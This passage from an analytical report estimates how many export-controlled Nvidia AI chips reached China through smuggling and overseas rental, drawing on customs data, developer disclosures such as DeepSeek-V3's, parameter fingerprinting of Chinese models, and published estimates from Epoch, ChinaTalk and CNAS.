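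The Taiwanese figures are most useful as a measure of what was available to smugglers. April's imports alone were worth almost as much as the whole two-year gap, so the supply of chips in Malaysia would not have limited smuggling.

### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

Nvidia's revenue figures for Singapore are based on where customers are billed, which can differ from where the products are shipped. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue, or almost $24 billion, to customers billed in Singapore. Nvidia says in the same report that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, that the products almost always go elsewhere, and that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief added that over 99% of the data-centre chip revenue billed to Singapore in the latest quarter came from US-based customers.

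The 18% therefore does not measure the flow of chips into Singapore. The smaller figure is harder to dismiss, because 2% of Nvidia's revenue that year was about $2.6 billion, enough for some 100,000 H100s. But 2% is only an upper limit on direct shipments, and some of those chips may have gone to Singapore's own data centres.

Neither figure would reveal the servers in Singapore's fraud cases, because the accused bought from server makers, and Nvidia's accounts show its sale to the server maker, not the later sale in Singapore. The accounts also have no separate line for Malaysia. Notebookcheck argues that a country that took 13% of Nvidia's sales would normally need one, but reporting by billing address makes it unnecessary.

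### Records of individual shipments

National totals can show that goods are missing, but identifying the goods and their sender takes records of individual shipments in which the exporter described the goods honestly. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced were worth $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is about the price of one server with eight H100s. Exporters were evidently sending restricted chips one server at a time and naming them in the paperwork.

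A search for Nvidia model names would have missed both Malaysian seizures because the paperwork mentioned only components. The 50 shipments also show that the mirror method can miss chips that are openly declared. If a Malaysian exporter and a Chinese importer both truthfully declare a restricted chip, the shipment appears in both countries' records and adds nothing to the gap between them.

### What Epoch's import explorer can see

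In October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, by Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz. It combines customs records from around the world with domestic production data to estimate where AI chips have gone. By its estimate, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself.

The explorer works well for large lawful flows, such as servers shipped from Taiwan to the United States. It can also capture smuggled chips if the Chinese importer declared them as servers, as the Malaysian finding suggests many importers did. Chips that entered China under a false description are much harder to locate with the explorer. When a server leaves Malaysia without an export record, it still appears to be there because Malaysia recorded the import, so smuggling can inflate the transit country's share as well as reduce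 China's. The explorer also sorts chips by location, so a server in Johor that Alibaba rents counts towards Malaysia.

### Routes that leave no trace

A server can reach China through Malaysia without adding to the mirror gap. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Gigabyte says a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had gone to Malaysia. This is probably the GB300 rack that Shanghai Shuoyao pledged as collateral for a loan. If Gigabyte built it in Taiwan and the importer gave the correct origin, it appears in China's figures as a Taiwanese server. At the average price of Megaspeed's November 2025 shipment, the rack's 72 chips would be worth about $3.2 million, none of which would show up in a comparison of Chinese and Malaysian records.

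The Supermicro case raises the same difficulty. The $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say reached China in spring 2025 would stand out in monthly customs data. But Supermicro assembled many of its servers in the United States, and the buyer was apparently in Thailand, so the importer could have declared an American, Taiwanese or Thai origin. A researcher looking for these servers would have to compare China's server imports from all countries with those countries' reported server exports to China.

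Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so chips that go no further don't appear in the mainland's trade figures. Sellers in Hong Kong may also send some chips abroad. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one says it gets them from Malaysia. Counting every chip that reaches Hong Kong as an addition to China's computing power would therefore slightly overstate the total.

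Some chips cross the border in luggage, and others are shipped under the same false description in both the export and import records. Neither method creates a discrepancy between the two sets of records. Luggage works for a few cards at a time, but false paperwork can hide whole pallets of servers.

Remote access leaves even less evidence, because the customs records for a cluster in Johor are the same whether the tenant is Chinese or Malaysian.

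## What can be inferred from what Chinese developers disclose about their chips?

Customs records can't show who uses a chip, but developers know which chips they used to train their models, and some Chinese developers publish this. The best-known disclosure is in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which states that DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours in total. These figures are consistent with the model's size, but they are not evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. DeepSeek has been less open about the newer chips that US officials accuse it of using.

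### Checking the DeepSeek-V3 training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and in about four more operations when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

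6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing this by 2.788 million chip-hours gives about 327 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic is about 990 trillion, so DeepSeek got a third of the peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, however, and got only a sixth of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. The work would take 57 days on 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek says the main stage took less than two months.

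DeepSeek's engineering also suggests that it used H800s. It reports a speed of 160 gigabytes per second for the links between chips in a server, which is plausible for the H800, whose links Nvidia limited to 400 gigabytes per second counting both directions. An H100's links are more than twice as fast as an H800's. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's processor cores to manage communication. This leaves fewer cores for computation, a tradeoff that makes most sense when links are slow.

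Nvidia's records also support the disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that a House committee obtained documents in which Nvidia described helping DeepSeek get more out of its H800s for R1, the reasoning model built on V3.

All this makes it very likely that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and that 2,048 were enough, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek used no more than that. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published model, but they have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens. If the true number were 30 trillion, the same chips could still have finished in the same time by running at a third of their peak 8-bit speed.

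DeepSeek says in the report that the 2.788 million hours also exclude earlier research and experiments. In one large experiment, DeepSeek tested 8-bit training by training a model similar to its earlier V2 on about a trillion tokens and comparing it with a 16-bit version. V2 activates 21 billion parameters, so the two runs together would have needed about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of V3's total. DeepSeek must have run many smaller tests, and it also needed chips to serve users.

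### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, 24 times as many as it used for V3's final run. That total includes about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and the other 30,000 would be H20s.

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests this was a misunderstanding, since the H100, H800 and H20 are all Hoppers. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, so SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hoppers come to about 24,500 H100e, about half of what Wang's figure implies.

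DeepSeek could have legally acquired most of the chips that SemiAnalysis estimates it has. ChinaTalk puts lawful sales to China at about 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s, so DeepSeek would have needed only 9% of those H800s and 2% of those H20s to match that estimate. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek and shares chips with it, also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any controls.

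The remaining 10,000 Hoppers are H100s, which make up a fifth of the Hoppers but two fifths of their computing capacity. These may not have been smuggled either. Patel and colleagues say the fleet is spread over several places, and until October 2023 a Chinese-owned company could generally buy H100s for a data centre in a country such as Singapore without a licence. DeepSeek could also have rented them. If all 10,000 were smuggled in 2024, they would be about 6% of Epoch AI's median estimate for that year.

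Few outsiders can check SemiAnalysis's numbers, because the details are in a data product that it sells. But the V3 report could be accurate even if DeepSeek had a large fleet. A fleet of 20,000 H800s and H100s provides 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final training run would have used 1.6% of them.

Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek had left computing figures out of its original R1 paper because they would have shown that it had more chips than people thought. When *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s at a cost of $294,000. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, this is 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on 512 chips. That is only 5% of V3's total, so DeepSeek had little reason to hide these figures. DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work.

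### Did DeepSeek use smuggled Blackwells?

In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using banned Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the sources said the chips were first installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. They said that after server companies had inspected the installations, the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China.

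The report put the number of chips in the thousands. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), DeepSeek did not respond, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched".

In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that a Grace Blackwell system, which weighs nearly two tonnes, was too big to smuggle in a backpack. Dismantling the system would avoid that problem. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026)). He was speaking of smuggling in general, so this doesn't confirm the story about DeepSeek, but Nvidia can no longer dismiss the story by claiming that no smuggling happens.

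A senior Trump administration official made a more specific accusation in February 2026. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips, and predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of their use before releasing the model. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

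DeepSeek released V4, presumably the model in question, that April. According to a Reuters story in Virginia Business, DeepSeek withheld V4 from Nvidia and AMD before its release, for reasons Reuters could not establish. There may therefore be no Nvidia support records for V4 like those for R1.

The best public evidence came from the model's own parameters, which retain traces of the random numbers that training started from. A chip generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, in a pattern that depends on how many processor cores the chip has. In November 2026 Will DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the traces, and published the results in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

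| Model | Developer and release | Chips that match | Estimated chips in the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Hopper | 2,000–2,500 (DeepSeek disclosed 2,048) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek, April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax, June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
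| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |

The matches are very unlikely to be chance. In a search of that size, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation, while the strongest evidence for each Blackwell model is at least 49 above. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. AMD chips in a special configuration could leave the same pattern in some cases, but DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the others. Anyone with the published models can repeat the search.

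The method identifies only the chip on which training started. A developer could generate the first random numbers on one machine and train the model on another, though it would have little reason to. The last column of the table is much less certain, because it assumes that the same kind of chip did all the training, at 35% of its peak speed. The full range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

The bigger gap in the evidence is where the chips were. DeepSeek could have used Blackwells in Malaysia or Thailand, where a Chinese company could generally rent them lawfully before November 2026. In early 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, which makes rental somewhat less likely. DeepSeek almost certainly had access to Blackwells, as the official said two months before V4 came out, but the claim that the chips were in Inner Mongolia still depends on a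 source the government has not disclosed.

DeepSeek's disclosures reveal little about how many export-controlled chips reach China. Unemployment Labs notes that the company disclosed H800s for V3 but lists no hardware disclosure for V4.

### Moonshot and the servers in Qingyang

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has a similar history. It disclosed that it used H800s for Kimi K2 and K2.5, and the parameters of both models match Hoppers. Within days of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The table matches K3 to a GB200 or GB300, which is consistent with Kratsios's statement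 about the type of chip but doesn't show whether the servers were in China or Thailand.

In November, Bloomberg found financing documents that indicate that Nvidia Blackwell chips are in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes an August deal for Moonshot to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300s in Qingyang, a city in western China. The rent was 432 million yuan (about $65 million), which Bloomberg calculated was 350% more than the going rate in the United States.

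The servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, using a loan of 200 million yuan ($30 million) from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank. It pledged the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security for the loan.

Moonshot disputes the documents, saying that it has no business relationship with the owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Lingmeixin or the bank may have corrected a mistake, or someone may have wanted to hide a real customer.

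Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers, and Supermicro said it did no business with them. Both statements could be true even if the servers were smuggled. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence, but Unemployment Labs says nobody has reported one for Blackwells.

Even if Moonshot did rent these servers, it can't have used them to train Kimi K3, because the contract dates from the month after the model's release. The servers also have the wrong type of chip, since a B300 has 148 active cores and K3's parameters match a chip with 152. At eight chips each, the 32 servers hold 256 B300s, about a tenth of the number of chips Unemployment Labs estimates for K3's final run. Moonshot might have wanted the servers for experiments or for serving users.

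Moonshot also had lawful ways to use Blackwells. It dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwells in Indonesia only after the United States announced its November rule on remote access, as The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports.

### Who has a reason to mislead?

The Qingyang documents are more reliable about the servers than about the tenant. A bank that accepts servers as security wants to know that they exist, what they are and where they are, because it may have to seize them. Lingmeixin also had reason to describe them accurately, but it could have borrowed more by overstating their price or naming a famous tenant. The loan alone comes to about $117,000 per chip, three times the manufacturer's price that Epoch's figures imply for a B200. Either B300s were extremely scarce in China or the documents overstated their price.

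Moonshot has reason to deny the deal whether or not it happened. It plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027, and *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company may raise $5 billion with the help of Western banks. Those banks would be wary of a client that had used smuggled chips.

Universities have less reason to exaggerate in procurement notices. A university names a chip in a tender so that the supplier knows what to deliver, and it gains nothing by inventing one. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that some buyers in such records are on US blacklists. Evidently these institutions did not expect to be punished at home for publishing. After a tender, the supplier may deliver late, substitute another chip or deliver nothing, so a notice of an award or a completed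 contract is better evidence than a request for bids.

Technical reports are read by other researchers who try to reproduce the results, so false details about the hardware risk embarrassment. But a developer gains prestige from needing few chips, and one that used smuggled chips has a reason to leave the hardware out and can do so. Both motives make the total number of chips look smaller. DeepSeek's published costs led many readers to think it had few chips, even though the company had stated that the V3 figure left out research and experiments.

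American sources have interests too. Nvidia has lobbied to sell more chips to China, and proof of smuggling makes that harder, so Huang's admission in December carries more weight than his earlier denials. The officials who accused DeepSeek and Moonshot may have wanted support for tighter controls, but they may also have had good intelligence they could not publish. The technical evidence later matched what they said about the chips, so it would be a mistake to dismiss their claims about the location, though nobody outside the government can check those.

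### From training runs to smuggled chips

The five Blackwell runs in the table would have needed about 6,600 to 9,250 chips in total. Epoch's estimate for 2025 implies about 140,000 smuggled Blackwells, so the five runs would account for only 5% to 7% of that number even if all their chips had been smuggled.

Developers own far more chips than they use in a final run. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek had about ten times as many H800s and H100s as it used for V3. If the four companies had the same ratio for Blackwells, they would have had 66,000 to 92,500 of them, roughly half to two thirds of Epoch's number for 2025. But this relies on one estimate for one company, and some or most of the chips could be rented outside China.

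A search of published models also misses models that companies keep to themselves and chips used only to serve users. It can't identify smuggled Hoppers, which made up most of Epoch's estimate for 2024, because an H100 or H200 leaves the same pattern as a legal H800. Some H200s are now legal too, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have entered mainland China since the United States began allowing sales.

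The newest Alibaba models that Unemployment Labs could read match Hopper chips, but Bloomberg's sources named Alibaba as a final customer in the Supermicro case. Alibaba may have used any Blackwells it received for other models or for its cloud customers, or the sources may be wrong.

We therefore can't tell from the models which estimate of the total is right, and the estimates differ widely. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip implied by the Supermicro case, that is about 1.2 million chips, while Epoch's medians for 2024 and 2025 add up to roughly 450,000. Part of the difference may be chips that arrived in 2026. Newer chips also use more power, so the SemiAnalysis figure could mean well under a million chips. Five training runs of a few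 thousand chips each would use only a small share of either total.

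## What share of China's AI computing power came through leaks?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and smuggled and rented chips together make up about half of the computing power they can use. Both shares depend heavily on how many chips China bought legally or made itself.

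### Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk has published the most detailed count, using Epoch's sales data and company reports. It covers chips sold through 2025, but the figures for some smaller Chinese makers stop in June of that year.

| Source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and AMD MI250X, before October 2022 | 201,000 | 63,000 |
| Nvidia A800 and H800, until October 2023 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
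| Nvidia H20, until April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | 1.2 million | 204,000 |
| Total | 4.4 million | 1.37 million |

The foreign chips total about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The Chinese chips total about 904,000 H100e. Their interval is wider, at 560,000 to 1.1 million, mainly because it is unclear how to convert Huawei's chips to H100e. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is the largest Chinese designer other than Huawei, with about 70,000 H100e.

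Epoch AI's smuggling report has no such table, but it says that the nearly 300,000 H100e in public allegations equal roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made. That implies about 1.2 million H100e from legal purchases and domestic production. ChinaTalk's figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei alone add up to 1.16 million. Epoch AI also counts only these three makers for China in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), so its 1.2 million probably leaves out the other Chinese designers.

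If legal and domestic sources supplied 1.2 million H100e, smuggled chips make up about 20% of the stock inside China at Epoch's low estimate of 290,000 H100e, 35% at its median of 660,000, and 57% at its high estimate of 1.6 million. Counting chips from the other Chinese designers lowers each share by two or three percentage points. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate of 452,000 H100e gives a share of about 25%.

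A Chinese government figure provides a rough check on the total. A reader of the ChinaTalk article cited an official speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is a million billion operations per second. An H100 does about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100e if officials count 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if they count 8-bit ones. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggling to the table gives about 2 million H100e. Some of the difference could be smuggled chips that their owners don't report.

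### Chips made abroad for Huawei

The table treats every Ascend as Chinese-made, but Huawei used front companies to have TSMC make some of the processors in Taiwan. ChinaTalk sorts Huawei's chips by model, not factory, so its figures don't show how many TSMC made.

The answer could change the share as much as any smuggling case. If, for illustration, half of Huawei's 700,000 H100e contained processors from TSMC, about 350,000 H100e would count as leaked instead of domestic. Leaked chips would then make up 50% of the stock inside China at Epoch's median, up from 33%. A share based on smuggled Nvidia chips alone can therefore leave out a large failure of the controls.

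### Does a chip's rated speed reflect its use?

H100e measures the speed on a chip's specification sheet. By that measure, an Ascend 910C is worth 0.77 H100e and a 910B about a third of one. Few developers get as much out of these chips as the ratings suggest, and the ratings don't include the time engineers spend on crashes and slow code. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

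Rated speed can also understate a chip's usefulness, as it does with the H20. During inference, when a finished model answers users, the chip often waits for data from its memory, so more memory bandwidth can help more than faster arithmetic. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than an H100 for inference. Rated speed would also understate the usefulness of a Chinese chip with plenty of fast memory.

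The smuggled share therefore depends on what the chips are used for. If Huawei's chips deliver half their rated value in training, the smuggled share under Epoch's median estimate rises from 33% to 39%. If each H20 counts as a full H100 for inference, the legal supply grows by almost 1.3 million H100e and the smuggled share falls to 20%.

Smuggled chips may also provide less computing power than they are rated for. Nvidia won't service them, and ChinaTalk says it is uncertain how easily other engineers can repair a large cluster. Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch subtracts burned-out chips from its estimate. Doing so would matter most for the A100s, some of which are now six years old.

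### Why did CNAS arrive at 10%?

CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For inference capacity, the range was 1% to 30% and the median 6%. Both medians are far below Epoch's 35%, although the two organisations' estimates of how many chips were smuggled in 2024 differ by only about a fifth.

The CNAS and Epoch estimates differ mainly because CNAS measured what arrived in 2024, while Epoch's share covers everything China had by the end of 2025. Almost three quarters of Epoch's smuggled total, 480,000 of 660,000 H100e, arrived in 2025. Smuggling grew that year, while legal sales of the H20, the largest legal source, stopped in April.

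The unit also affects the estimated share. CNAS's smuggled chips convert to only 103,000 H100e because CNAS assumed that about a third of them were not Hoppers. Replacing that figure with Epoch's 2024 figure of 159,000 H100e would raise CNAS's share from 10% to about 15%.

The rest of the gap arises because CNAS compares the smuggled chips with a larger total. If 103,000 H100e were 10% of new training capacity, China acquired about a million H100e in 2024 alone. That is nearly as much as Epoch's figures allow for all legal and domestic sources through the end of 2025. CNAS must have credited the other sources, which include Huawei's Ascends, with much more capacity than Epoch does. The share for inference is lower because the H20 counts for more in a measure of inference.

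### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Remote access is probably larger than smuggling, and the evidence for its size is even weaker. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds ranges for clusters dedicated to Chinese companies and for capacity rented in American, European and other Asian data centres, then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered deals. The multiplier is a guess, like Epoch's detection rate for smuggling.

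The largest uncertainty comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Grunewald thinks the two companies' biggest joint cluster in Southeast Asia may reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 625,000 H100e, or three fifths of ChinaTalk's median for the whole world. An estimate of remote access can therefore change a great deal depending on when this site is counted.

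King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated an upper limit starting from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left about 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier labs use left 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduced this to 9 million. China could reach that limit only by renting every available chip, which is impossible because other customers rent them too. King's lower limit is 670,000 H100e, the sum of deals that journalists and companies have disclosed. King thinks the truth is probably close to this lower limit if the reports are accurate.

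If there are many undisclosed deals, 670,000 would be a minimum rather than a best guess. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The US government doesn't seem to have had a count either, since BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

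Electricity provides a check on ChinaTalk's median. About two thirds of China's overseas rentals are in Southeast Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Two thirds of 1.03 million H100e is about 680,000. If half of the chips are Blackwells, that is about 390,000 chips. At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip implied by the Supermicro case, they would need about 490 megawatts. Malaysia had about 1,300 megawatts of data-centre capacity in mid-2025, and Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of it, or at least 585 megawatts, has Chinese owners or tenants. ChinaTalk's median is therefore possible, but only if most of this capacity runs AI chips and not ordinary servers.

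ChinaTalk's total for all sources, including remote access, is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague, Nick Corvino, separately estimated how many chips China would need to train and serve its models, and ChinaTalk reports that he also got about 2.8 million. The two researchers did not compare numbers until they had finished. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because the demand estimate depends on how fully companies use their chips. If chips run at 20% of their peak speed instead of 40%, the same work takes twice as many chips. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

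### Who rents, and for what?

The biggest known customers are China's largest internet companies. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100e, nearly as much computing power as all the H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China under the new US licences. ChinaTalk's median is about 27 times the size of Tencent's deal.

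Moonshot's abandoned plan to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia suggests that smaller developers rent too. Carnegie also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

Many of these customers reserve capacity for five to seven years. A contract that long makes a rented cluster almost as dependable as an owned one, as long as the rules don't change, so there is good reason to include such clusters in China's total. Chips rented for a week are harder to attribute to China, because an American customer may be using them the next week.

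Companies that rent chips abroad have to get their training data there. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases that held 15 hard drives each, the Wall Street Journal reported. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it home. At eight chips per server, they had about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek says it used for V3's final run.

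This story makes it hard to accept ChinaTalk's view that long-distance delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, but they are all in the same building, and the engineers in China only need to send data in, check on progress and copy the finished model. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader of the article pointed out. A more important limit is that the rented chips are in many places, so no company can use the whole million H100e for a single model.

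Wallstreetcn's August 2026 article *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* quotes people in the data-centre industry as saying that many companies now train models abroad and run them at home. Training needs the most powerful chips, while Chinese chips and H20s can handle much of the inference. Rented chips therefore probably account for a larger share of frontier training than of China's total computing power.

### Smuggled and rented chips together

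In November 2026 Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. The published estimates broadly support this. These shares use ChinaTalk's 1.37 million H100e for legal and domestic chips:

| Smuggled | Rented | Smuggled share of total | Combined share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk: 452,000 | ChinaTalk: 1.03 million | 16% | 52% |
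| Epoch: 660,000 | King's lower limit: 670,000 | 24% | 49% |
| Epoch: 660,000 | ChinaTalk: 1.03 million | 22% | 55% |
| Epoch's low end: 290,000 | ChinaTalk's low end: 600,000 | 13% | 39% |
| Epoch's high end: 1.6 million | ChinaTalk's high end: 1.8 million | 34% | 71% |

The last two rows are less likely than the ends of a 90% interval, because both estimates would have to be very low or very high at once.

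The combined share measures how much China depends on advanced chips that American rules were meant to keep from it. It doesn't measure lawbreaking, because most of the rented computing power was lawful when Chinese companies used it. The roughly 460,000 H100e of legal purchases belong in a separate group for this measure, although many of those chips would be illegal to sell to China today without a licence.

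Garcia Herrero cites a lower share for rented chips from the Institute for Progress, which puts them at 23% of China's total in 2026 and 32% by 2027. ChinaTalk's figures give 36% for rented chips alone. The difference is probably not in the number of rented chips, since ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the South China Morning Post, gives about a million H100e for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (The second number happens to match ChinaTalk's total for all sources, but it covers remote access only.)

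If a million H100e is 23% of the total, China would have about 3.3 million H100e at home in 2026, well above the 2 million it had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch and ChinaTalk. Large legal imports of H200s could have filled that gap, but they had not arrived by November, so the 23% is too low if it assumes them.

### New supply in 2026

The Institute for Progress estimated in March 2026 that the January rule could allow exports of 787,000 to a million H200s. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million, at around $27,000 each, and Nvidia had about 950,000 in stock. Yet Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, at most about 5% of the number the rule could allow. Measured in H100 equivalents, those chips provided less than a fifth of the computing power China gained from the H20.

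Chinese factories can't easily make up the difference. The Institute for Progress estimates that a million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as the chips China could make in 2026, which implies domestic production of about 250,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei alone averaged about 350,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 figure is probably lower because high-bandwidth memory is scarce, and factories can make more processors than they have memory for. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

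Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the largest in China by AI computing capacity, with up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

Grunewald forecast that smugglers would bring in about 20,000 B300-equivalents (50,000 H100e) in 2026, about 90% below Epoch's median for 2025. The forecast for new chips from all sources was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Smuggled chips would therefore be about 6% of new supply, or 3% to 13% across that interval.

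The newer figures raise that share even if the smuggling forecast is right. With 250,000 H100e of Chinese chips, 40,000 H200s and 50,000 H100e of smuggled chips, smuggling would account for about 15% of the new computing power inside China. If smuggling instead continued at Epoch's estimated 2025 pace, it would account for more than 60%. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips is hard to reconcile with a 90% fall in smuggling, but SemiAnalysis gives no separate total for 2026.

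## Has tighter enforcement in third countries reduced the flow?

Smuggling probably became harder after the Supermicro arrests in March 2026 but continued on a large scale. If it fell by 90% in 2026, as Grunewald's forecast implies, the arrests and new rules of the past two years may have worked very well. Resale prices in China are consistent with a large fall, since a server with eight B300s cost about five times as much in November 2026 as it had a year earlier. But trade records for 2026 show billions of dollars' worth of what look like AI servers still entering the country. There is little sign that Malaysia's 2025 permit rule did much on its own.

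### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports of advanced American AI chips. Bloomberg reports that exporters must also tell the trade ministry if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the chips. The obvious way to test the effect of these rules is to check whether the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade narrowed afterwards.

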